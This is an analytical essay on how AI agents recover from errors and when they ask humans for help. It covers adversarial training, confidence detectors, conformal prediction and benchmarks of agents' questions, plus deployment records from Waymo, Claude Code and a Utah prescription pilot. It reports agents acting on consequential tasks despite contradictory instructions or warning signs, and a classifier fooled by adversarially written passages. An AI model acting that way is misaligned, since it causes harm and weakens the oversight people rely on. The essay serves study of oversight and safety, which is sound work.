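The experiment doesn't show that real failures are better training data than planted ones, because it didn't include a model trained on planted errors in the same setting. The student also didn't become good at recovering. It completed 4.7% of tasks when it took over immediately after a mistake, up from 1.2%, and none when it took over 20 or more steps later. Noticing a mistake didn't help much either. Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent noticed the mistake succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared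 with 12.2% for the others. The test is hard, though, because it includes only mistakes from runs that had failed.

Stored corrections barely helped in mathematics, but stored recoveries may have helped here because a desktop agent can check its work. It can open a spreadsheet and see that a value is wrong, whereas Kumar and colleagues' model had nothing to check its answer against. The examples also included failures by several agents, which may make them less specific to one version of one model. The trained student was better than Kimi-K3, a stronger model, at recovering from Kimi-K3's mistakes if it took over within ten steps. When it took over immediately after the mistake, it succeeded on 16.6% of these tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3.

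The hints could help anyone short of expert time because the student usually performs the recovery itself and needs only a pointer to what went wrong, whereas most of the other methods require the expert to perform it. A support worker could write "Finance does not have this request" next to a line in a practice ticket, let the agent try several times and approve the best attempt. That might take her less than the two minutes she needs for an ordinary answer. But somebody still has to build the practice tickets and decide which attempts count as successful. Hu and colleagues could automate both because their tasks had known answers, although experts also had to repair unrelated mistakes in the failed runs.

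In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to repair a 9-billion-parameter student's failed attempts at tasks in a computer terminal. They saved the state of the machine after each failure, and the stronger model continued from there. It was told that the earlier attempt had failed, but not why. Training on about 6,000 successful repairs raised the student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%, or five more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Without a comparison with training on ordinary successful runs, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from using repairs.

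They then used reinforcement learning in which the student, besides starting tasks afresh, made 16 attempts to recover from each of a selection of its latest failures. This raised the score to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The recovery attempts address the problem Kumar and colleagues found, because the failures change along with the student. Xie and colleagues also criticise TermiGen, an earlier project that planted handmade errors in terminal tasks, for using mistakes that agents may not make. They list its 32-billion-parameter agent at 19.3% on the same benchmark, but the two agents differ in too many ways for the scores to show whether handmade errors are worse for training.

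### Searching for rare failures before release

All these methods collect failures by letting an agent work until it fails. That is too slow for a failure that happens once in tens of thousands of runs. An alternative is adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on those inputs.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with people searching for failures. A language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. These fictional injuries were harmless, but they stood for the kind of event that must never happen after release.

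Contractors wrote story passages in which someone got hurt but which the classifier did not flag. Some used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The researchers trained new classifiers on these passages and on automatic paraphrases of them.

The contractors then needed about twice as long to fool the classifier. The average time per passage rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. At those rates, the support worker, working without the tool, could find 300 failures in her 100 hours before such training, or about 136 after one course of it. If she instead checked live payments and one in 1,000 was wrong, she would find only 12 errors in the same time.

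But the failures people find may not be the ones that happen in use. On about 100,000 ordinary story passages, the original classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries, and the later ones missed two or three. This shows no improvement, though a modest one could not have been detected with so few misses. The low miss rate also depended on a very cautious setting that blocked about a quarter of harmless passages.

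Four months later, Ziegler reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The project had aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and he wrote that it "fell well short of that target". The team's first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague found a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

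Ziegler's explanations are partly speculation, but several would also apply to a refund agent. The classifier was too small to learn from the examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages as harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious. The contractors also had an incentive to write borderline cases, which were the easiest to get past the classifier, so the training data contained few blatant injuries. A support worker with a quota of failures to find might likewise submit many debatable goodwill credits and few payments to the wrong account.

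Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the contractors' passages instead of becoming more reliable in general. Wu and colleagues' models, which caught planted errors but missed real ones, had a similar weakness. The contractors had found a few tricks and reused them, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting passages with the tool. Ziegler proposed retraining after every small batch of new failures, so that old tricks would soon stop working and people would have to find new ones. The search would then resemble running DAgger before release, except that people would choose the states, and the system's latest version would determine which were still worth an expert's time.

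## Tests of language-model agents that ask for help

Any search before release will miss some failures, and the support worker can't read every live ticket to find them. If the agent asked her for help at the right moments, she would only have to read the tickets that need her. It should ask when the chance that it is about to make an error, multiplied by the harm that error would do, exceeds the value of the time she would spend answering.

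### What a question is worth

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 tasks and gets 2% of them wrong. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An error costs the shop $500 and an answer costs $8, so asking is worth the $8 when the chance of error is above 8/500, or 1.6%. The shop has a detector, a program that flags 80% of the tasks the agent would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right.

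| Policy | Questions | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | $10,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | $8,000 |
| Ask when flagged | 114 | 4 | $2,912 |

The agent would have been right without help on 98 of its 114 questions. Asking is still worthwhile, because about 14% of flagged tasks would have gone wrong. Each answer therefore prevents an average loss of $70. Among unflagged tasks, the chance of error is only 0.45%, and checking one would save an average of $2.26.

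The shop could also spend $3,000 of the support worker's time on recorded tickets. If training on them halves the error rate, the cost of asking her when the detector raises a flag falls to $1,856 per 1,000 tasks, and the savings cover the $3,000 after about 2,800 tasks. Without the detector, they would cover it after 600. The recordings also reduce what the detector saves per 1,000 tasks from $7,088 to $3,144, so recording tickets and answering questions are partly substitutes as uses of her time.

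These calculations assume that the expert is always right, that she answers without delay and that the mix of tasks stays the same. If 1% of her answers are wrong, always asking leaves ten errors and costs $13,000, more than never asking, while asking when flagged costs $3,482. Her answer then reduces the chance of error only to 1%, so a question is worth its price only if that chance was above 2.6% beforehand, and the agent should ask about fewer tasks than if she were always right.

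### Telling likely failures from likely successes

Researchers often rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If the confidence scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the shop's detector has an AUROC of about 0.93. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch only about 46% of errors while flagging 10% of sound tasks. With that weaker detector, the shop would do better to flag about a third of sound tasks, for a total cost of about $5,000.

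The simplest signal is the agent's own stated confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked another copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
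| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A developer can easily correct overestimates by rescaling them against past results, but rescaling leaves the order of the tasks unchanged, so it can't improve an AUROC close to chance. Estimates made partway through a task were little better. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks and GPT's during 71%. The drops were similar in size whether the task later succeeded or failed, so an agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would be asking almost at random.

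Disagreement can also signal when to ask for help, as in ThriftyDAgger. A developer can run a language model several times with different examples in the prompt and ask the expert when the answers differ. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tried this with 20 prompts in *Robots That Ask For Help*, which took 20 times the computing. In some scenarios, none of the 20 answers was right. Different models can also make the same mistakes. When Kaddour's three models estimated their chances of success before starting, they agreed on whether a task would succeed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

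A developer can instead train a separate predictor on past runs whose outcomes are known. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that uses the probabilities a model gave to its own words throughout a run, not only at the last action. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared several predictors on three coding models, each working on three kinds of task. The average AUROC was 0.55 for a predictor based on overall word probability, 0.70 for the method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, and 0.76 for a predictor that used the model's internal activations at the end of each action. The activation-based predictor needs access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model usually lacks. It also averages over the whole run, so it is better suited to checking finished work than to deciding whether to ask a question partway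 through.

The agent can also learn to state its confidence more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model at each step with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails. When the true chance of success is 70%, the average reward is highest at c = 0.7, and overstating or understating confidence lowers it. On recorded runs in three text-based environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

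Much of that gain came from two simple signals, the step number and the length of the output. These alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, presumably because long runs tend to fail. With their effect removed, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81. In live tests, the trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A refund agent with this skill could send hard tickets to the support worker at the outset, but it might not notice that it had just picked the wrong account on an easy one.

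### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a promise about how many errors will get through. Conformal prediction adds one, whatever the quality of the score. Ren and colleagues built it into KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability.
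2. Beforehand, people mark the right option in 400 example scenarios.
3. For a target of 85%, the software finds the cut-off that the right option reached in 341 of the 400 examples, slightly more than 85%. Suppose this is a probability of 0.1.
4. In a new scenario, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

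The right option is then among those kept in at least 85% of new scenarios. If the person always picks it when it is there, the robot chooses correctly at least that often. For tasks with several steps, the software sets the cut-off using the lowest probability given to any right step in each example, so the guarantee covers the whole task. This also avoids covariate shift because, as long as the guarantee holds, the person's answers keep the robot on the correct path, where the calibration examples came from.

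The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so an agent at a refund desk could handle common tickets almost perfectly and get a rare kind wrong every time. It also assumes that the person helps correctly, that the text given to the model describes everything relevant, and that the chosen action works. In a kitchen test, 87% of the robot's plans were right but only 76% of its tasks succeeded. The targets were also far below what a shop would accept for payments. With a target of 99%, the four hardest of the 400 examples would determine the cut-off.

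The robots needed a great deal of human time to be reliable. In a food-sorting test with a 75% target, help raised task success from 38% to 74%, but the robot asked for it on 58% of steps and in 92% of runs. A weaker model needs help more often. GPT-3.5 still met its target in the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for the main model. Marking the 400 examples for multi-step tasks took about four hours, so even a system built around live questions uses some of the expert's time in advance.

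The calibration examples must also resemble later work. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage, the share of cases in which the right answer is among those kept, fell from 90% to 74% when other AI agents unanimously backed a wrong answer. On some low-confidence questions it fell from 87% to 47%, while the average that a developer would monitor was still 76%. A customer who keeps insisting that staff promised a refund might have a similar effect, though the experiments didn't cover that. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, which improved coverage when the subject matter changed. This method is less obviously useful against social pressure, which changes the model's scores while the question stays the same.

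### Asking now or waiting

An agent that isn't sure whether to ask can often find out more first. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone has to decide at each moment whether to stop or wait for more information. The expert here is a larger model. At step t of T, the smaller one has an estimate B of the chance that its finished answer will be right. If it compares asking now with never asking, it should hand over when

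B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

where q is the chance that the expert is right, γ the price of asking, L the cost of an error and κ the cost of each further step. With the shop's figures and a perfect expert, the threshold at the last step is 1 − 8/500, or 98.4%, which is the 1.6% rule again.

This formula ignores the option of asking later. In a 40-step simulation with an expert who was right 90% of the time, an agent that followed the formula handed over 68% of tasks, most at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. Shaikh then calculated the best policy by working backwards from the last step. It handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right at a lower total cost. Its threshold stayed between 2% and 8% before the last step, so the agent kept going unless it was almost certain to fail. At the last step, the threshold jumped to 75%.

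Waiting to ask does little harm in this simulation because the agent's actions have no consequences until its final answer. A refund agent can safely wait while it looks up an order, but a question about a payment or promise is useful only before the agent makes it.

Inaccurate estimates can undo the benefit of any threshold. Shaikh proves that, under the formula above, they add at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success to the cost per task. When errors cost $500, an average gap of two percentage points could add as much as $10 per task, more than the price of asking the support worker about every task.

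The test on real models was narrower. On 257 Python problems, the small model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. Handing over as soon as the estimate fell below 50% sent 37% of problems to the larger model, and together they solved 74.7%. Waiting for a complete answer before deciding whether to hand over took about 43% more generated text to reach a similar score. These figures count text from both models equally, ignoring any extra expense of running the larger one. The test used a fixed threshold, so it did not evaluate the more elaborate policy. The larger model, acting as the expert, also failed on 43 of the 97 problems the small model couldn't solve, so it was less reliable on the problems where the agent needed help.

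### Questioning a person

Wang, He and Lu (2026; not the group that studied Taobao), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tested an agent that gets help from human experts in the game Minecraft. The agent may know, for example, that it needs stone but not that digging down is the best way to find it. Under a fixed rule, it asks for help once it has failed at the same stage more than three times. A second language model then questions the expert, follows up on vague answers and turns the advice into a plan. This model learned to do so by reinforcement learning on a set of general-knowledge questions, without any Minecraft training.

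Ten people with experience of the game each helped with 15 tasks. In a simpler version, the expert had to read the agent's raw log and write advice directly.

| Kind of help | Medium tasks completed | Expert time per task | Hard tasks completed | Expert time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0 s | 10% | 0 s |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 81 s | 68% | 310 s |
| Trained model asks questions | 96% | 33 s | 82% | 79 s |

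On hard tasks, the trained questioner needed a little under two minutes of expert time for each additional success, compared with about nine minutes when the expert read the log. Experts thus spend much of their time on an answer working out what the agent is doing, and good questions can reduce that time. The measurements start when the expert begins to read, so they exclude waiting and the interruption itself.

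When the agent had to make a stone pickaxe, raising the failure limit from one to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%, but success fell sharply at higher limits. The rule depends on failures being visible, which they are in Minecraft but often aren't at a refund desk.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how well agents notice such gaps on their own. They took 300 programming and database tasks and put three to five gaps in most of them, such as a missing value, an ambiguous term or two contradictory instructions. In a database task, for example, the agent might be asked for "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied the missing information only if the question was about one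 of the gaps.

| Model and kind of task | Gaps missed | Needless questions | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 45% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 77% | 46% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 41% | 64% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 39% | 46% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 77% | 44% | 67% | 2% |
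| GPT-5.4, programming | 73% | 48% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 64% | 53% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 65% | 74% | 69% | 9% |

Success means that at least one of three attempts passed. Agents that couldn't ask questions almost never succeeded, because the researchers had selected tasks that models couldn't pass by guessing. The last column is a strict measure because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of noticing each gap will notice all four in a task only 14% of the time.

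The benchmark's main score gives equal weight to missed gaps and needless questions. In the worked example of the refund desk, 86% of the questions are needless, but asking them is still right because an error costs over 60 times as much as an answer. At those costs, the missed gaps are a much bigger problem than the needless questions.

Preparing better instructions would not easily have replaced answering questions during the work, because most gaps became apparent only after the work had begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

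An agent also has to ask before the answer comes too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it after the agent had done a set share of the work. On one benchmark, when the missing piece was the goal, 78% of tasks succeeded at least once in three attempts if the agent received it after 10% of the work, and 50% if it received it after 30%. Supplying the goal after 70% of the work was no better than never supplying it, which gave 40%. Information about which data to use helped until about halfway. Supplying it after 90% of the work gave a lower success rate than never supplying it, 25% compared with 33%, though some of these percentages come from small groups.

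The same researchers let three models choose when to ask, in 100 sessions each. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. When questions come this late, a slow answer can hurt the result even if the expert is right, unless the agent stops work while it waits.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly 81% of the time but held back correctly only 59% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at holding back.

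Agents were also no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to report information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. When the problem emerged during the work, in 74% of failures the agent went ahead after a tool had shown it the warning sign.

How often models ask for clarification changes between generations. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found that assistants asked clarifying questions in an average of 24.2% of the cases that called for them, while the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. But it tested conversations, where stopping to ask doesn't interrupt a long piece of work.

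### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. During reinforcement learning, it received 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a bonus based on the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it missed fewer gaps, asked fewer needless questions and completed more of the 30 test tasks. Training on database work also improved its results in programming, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than the typical gaps of one subject.

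The points determine how cautious the agent becomes. Leaving aside the final bonus, asking a question raises the agent's expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of being useful. The refund agent should ask whenever that chance exceeds 1.6%, so its penalty for a needless question would have to be only about 1/60 of the reward for a useful one. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) reports a related difficulty in work with simulated customers. Its agents learned what to ask more easily than when to stop asking.

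This kind of training also takes expert work in advance. People created the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' tasks and recorded the right answers, and every task went through five or six rounds of human review. A support worker could make similar tasks from old tickets by deleting a detail from each and noting what the agent should have asked. This preparation would make the time she spends answering the agent's questions during deployment more useful, though nobody has measured how many hours of preparation it would take to be worthwhile.

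### Confident errors

An agent doesn't ask for help when it is wrong but confident. In the worked example, the four errors that the detector misses account for $2,000 of the $2,912 total cost. If such errors look just like successes, flagging more tasks catches them only at great expense. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

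Shaikh simulated the effect by making some failing runs produce the same signals as successful ones. Disguising 30% of failures this way lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% and reduced the share of tasks on which the agent asked for help from 47% to 37%. A shop might easily mistake such a drop in questions for an improvement in its agent.

Another option is to have something other than the agent look for mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues tried telling a reviewing model to search for bugs before it estimated the chance that the work was correct, rather than just asking for the estimate. The share of failed tasks that it rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%, and the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. At that price, reviewing 1,000 refund tasks would cost $520. The shop would recover this by catching two more errors, as long as the reviewer didn't also flag many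 more tasks that the agent had handled correctly.

The reviewer was still a copy of the model that had done the work. With GPT, the search for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so rescaling the estimates would have worked as well. With Gemini and Claude, it lowered them more for bad work, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure of the difference. A monitor with its own source of information should be less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. For example, a program that checks Finance's queue can catch a false claim about the queue no matter how confident the agent is.

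Fixed approval points don't depend on the agent's confidence. The shop could require approval for every payment above a certain size, which would add the caution that Liu and colleagues found missing before consequential actions. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority.

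Suppose 100 of the 1,000 refund tasks need approval and contain half of the 20 errors. The detector already flags about 17 of these tasks, so reviewing the rest adds $664 and catches two more errors, which saves $1,000. The total cost falls from $2,912 to $2,576. The extra reviews save money only if the errors are concentrated where the shop expects them and the support worker notices them. If she approves payments without reading them, the shop pays for the reviews without catching any more errors.

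Random checks of unflagged tasks can catch errors nobody expected and reveal that the detector has stopped working. They don't pay for themselves through the errors they prevent, since reviewing 50 unflagged tasks costs $400 and saves about $113 on average. But if a new kind of fraud raised the error rate among unflagged tasks to 5%, 50 checks would have a 92% chance of finding at least one case, provided the support worker recognised it. Her answers would also provide calibration examples from the shop's current mix of tasks, which conformal prediction needs and old tickets can't supply.

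## Records of deployed systems

The support worker's answer to a live question may settle only one ticket, or it may also make later questions unnecessary. The refund desk's detector led to 114 questions per 1,000 tasks at $8 each. If nothing changes, the shop will pay $912 per 1,000 tasks for as long as the agent runs. Suppose a quarter of the questions concern parcels held at customs, and a developer can turn her answers into a reliable rule for $2,000. The rule would save $228 per 1,000 tasks and pay for itself after about 8,800 tasks.

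Operators of driverless cars, coding agents and a prescription service have published records of how much they rely on people during deployment. These records cover surges in demand and changes in users' habits, which short experiments rarely capture. But the companies choose what to publish, and they have a commercial interest in making their products look good.

### Driverless cars that ask for advice

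A driverless vehicle can ask a person for advice and still drive itself. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes workers who advise Aurora's driverless trucks about unusual road closures, for example, but can't steer them. If nobody answers, the truck should still make itself safe, perhaps by pulling off the freeway. Aurora was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in February 2026. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its own procedure in its reply to Markey:

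1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question, sometimes even when its software could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the question to a free worker with the right certification. Nobody has been watching the car until then.
3. The car's software stays in control while it waits. In the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the worker replies.
4. Otherwise the worker answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car's software can accept or reject the advice.
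5. The worker returns to the pool and takes a question from another car.

Tesla is an exception, because its workers can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars give over 400,000 rides a week, which works out to at most about 1.8 minutes of worker time per ride. The time spent advising cars is even shorter, since some of these workers deal with collisions and the police, and others are waiting for a question.

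Waymo withheld its staffing ratio as confidential. The figure of 43 is not that ratio, and not every car is on the road at once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one worker can serve so many cars because the cars rarely need help or because each request takes little time to answer.

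### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a worker to confirm this. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to congestion. Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

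Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or how long the cars waited, so the figures here are invented to illustrate why a staff that is normally large enough may suddenly be far too small. Suppose 70 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 requests a minute, and the cars normally send 70 a minute. If the cars run into difficulty independently, requests exceed 100 in a minute only about once every two or three days, and the workers can still keep up.

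If a power cut produced 1,000 extra requests in one minute, the last car would wait about seven minutes, and the backlog would take about 14 minutes to clear because ordinary requests would keep arriving. But the extra requests would add only 1% to the day's total, so a manager who staffed for average demand would hardly notice them in the records. Answering them all within a minute would take about 535 workers, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. A real power cut also lasts much longer than a minute, and a car that gets past one dark traffic signal soon reaches another.

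Delays can make the original problem worse. Stopping to ask is usually the cautious choice for a single car, but hundreds of waiting cars can obstruct a city's traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Workers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's remedies included better emergency procedures and a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

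Another remedy is to reduce demand before the workers fall behind. Zoox, a rival taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its workers are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. A refund desk could have a similar surge if a courier lost a day's parcels or an update broke the payment system. The desk could stop the agent from taking the affected tickets, or hold the payments until the support worker caught up. The agent should also have a higher threshold for asking questions during a surge, because each answer delays the others, but questions about irreversible payments should still go to the support worker first.

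### A wrong answer from a remote worker

In January 2026, a remote worker's mistake led a Waymo car to pass a school bus illegally in Austin, Texas. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident. The car, which was empty, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It sent a worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

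The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board hasn't determined the probable cause. But the car had already stopped, so waiting would have been better than acting on the answer. Markey's office cites the incident to dispute the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. Software can easily reject a suggested path that a cyclist is blocking, but rejecting a worker's description of the scene is much harder when the car requested help because its own reading was uncertain. Supervisors in the experiments also often gave poor corrections, but this worker was answering a yes-or-no question.

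A wrong answer affects one car unless the company also trains its software on that answer. Waymo logs every exchange between a worker and a car and audits them regularly, while Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product. Neither company told Markey that it trains its software directly on the workers' answers. The power-cut update is the clearest case of work done once reducing later work, because one change by Waymo's engineers should reduce questions from the entire fleet.

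Waymo also says that improvements to its software have materially reduced requests per mile, but it gives no figures. Even if that is right, the total number of requests can grow. If requests per mile halve while the fleet drives three times as far, workers get 50% more requests.

### Coding agents and the habits of their users

A coding agent usually has one supervisor, the person who gave it the task. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people supervise its agent, Claude Code, using data that included about 500,000 interactive sessions. At the time, the default settings required a person to approve each action. The study counts turns, and a turn is the work done between one user message and the next.

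New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These two trends may be compatible, because someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it to stop a bad action, while someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt.

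On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. The reasons were mostly ordinary:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | Claude seemed stuck or slow | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

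These rates of asking don't show how many necessary questions Claude failed to ask. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, where the researchers knew what was missing, agents that frequently asked questions still missed many gaps.

The change with experience may also partly reflect which users stayed, so the figures don't prove that individual users grow more trusting with practice. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before reaching that number, which would raise the approval rate among those who remained. Experienced users may also set different tasks, and Anthropic notes that some were simply changing the default to suit their preferences.

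Evidence from other companies is limited. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code logs with productivity data from the code-hosting site GitHub and focuses on the longest turns. It gives an outside view of how people use Claude Code, but can't show whether users of other agents behave the same way.

### What an approval is worth

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more detailed figures on approval. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan may deserve more thought than one of a hundred commands, though people can also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

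An approval rate of 97% doesn't show that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. A reviewer who rejects a few commands at random would look the same in the usage logs.

Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at risk, so they may have paid less attention than real users. Anthropic was also promoting automatic checks as a replacement for most of these requests, which gave it a reason to publish evidence that manual approval works badly. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that asking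 people to approve every action makes them pay less attention to the dangerous ones.

In the autonomy study, about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. If software could reliably identify those actions and request approval only for them, people would review about one action in 125. A refund agent would need approval more often, because sending money to customers is a large part of its job.

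Usage logs can't show how much harm supervision prevents. An interruption may stop an agent from deleting a database, or it may cut short work that would have turned out well. A session without interruptions may have caused damage that nobody has found. To measure the benefit, a company could require approval in randomly chosen sessions and later compare the damage with that in other sessions, as the Taobao study assigned workers at random. The company would need many sessions, because serious damage is rare.

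Anthropic analyses sessions from accounts that have agreed to the use of their data for training, but its figures don't show how much approvals and interruptions improve later models. Users can reuse an answer without any training by telling Claude Code not to ask about that kind of command again. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A stored answer saves the user's attention each time it applies, but it still applies when the original answer would no longer be right.

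### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has planned how to reduce an expert's involvement. Since January 2026, the state has let the company Doctronic test an AI system that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

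The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

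In every phase, the system must pass a case to a doctor if it is complicated, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

News reports describe the thresholds differently. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which could mean many more reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the thresholds may have changed.

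The Utah Department of Commerce says in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, not just reach 250 patients, before phase one can end. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark.

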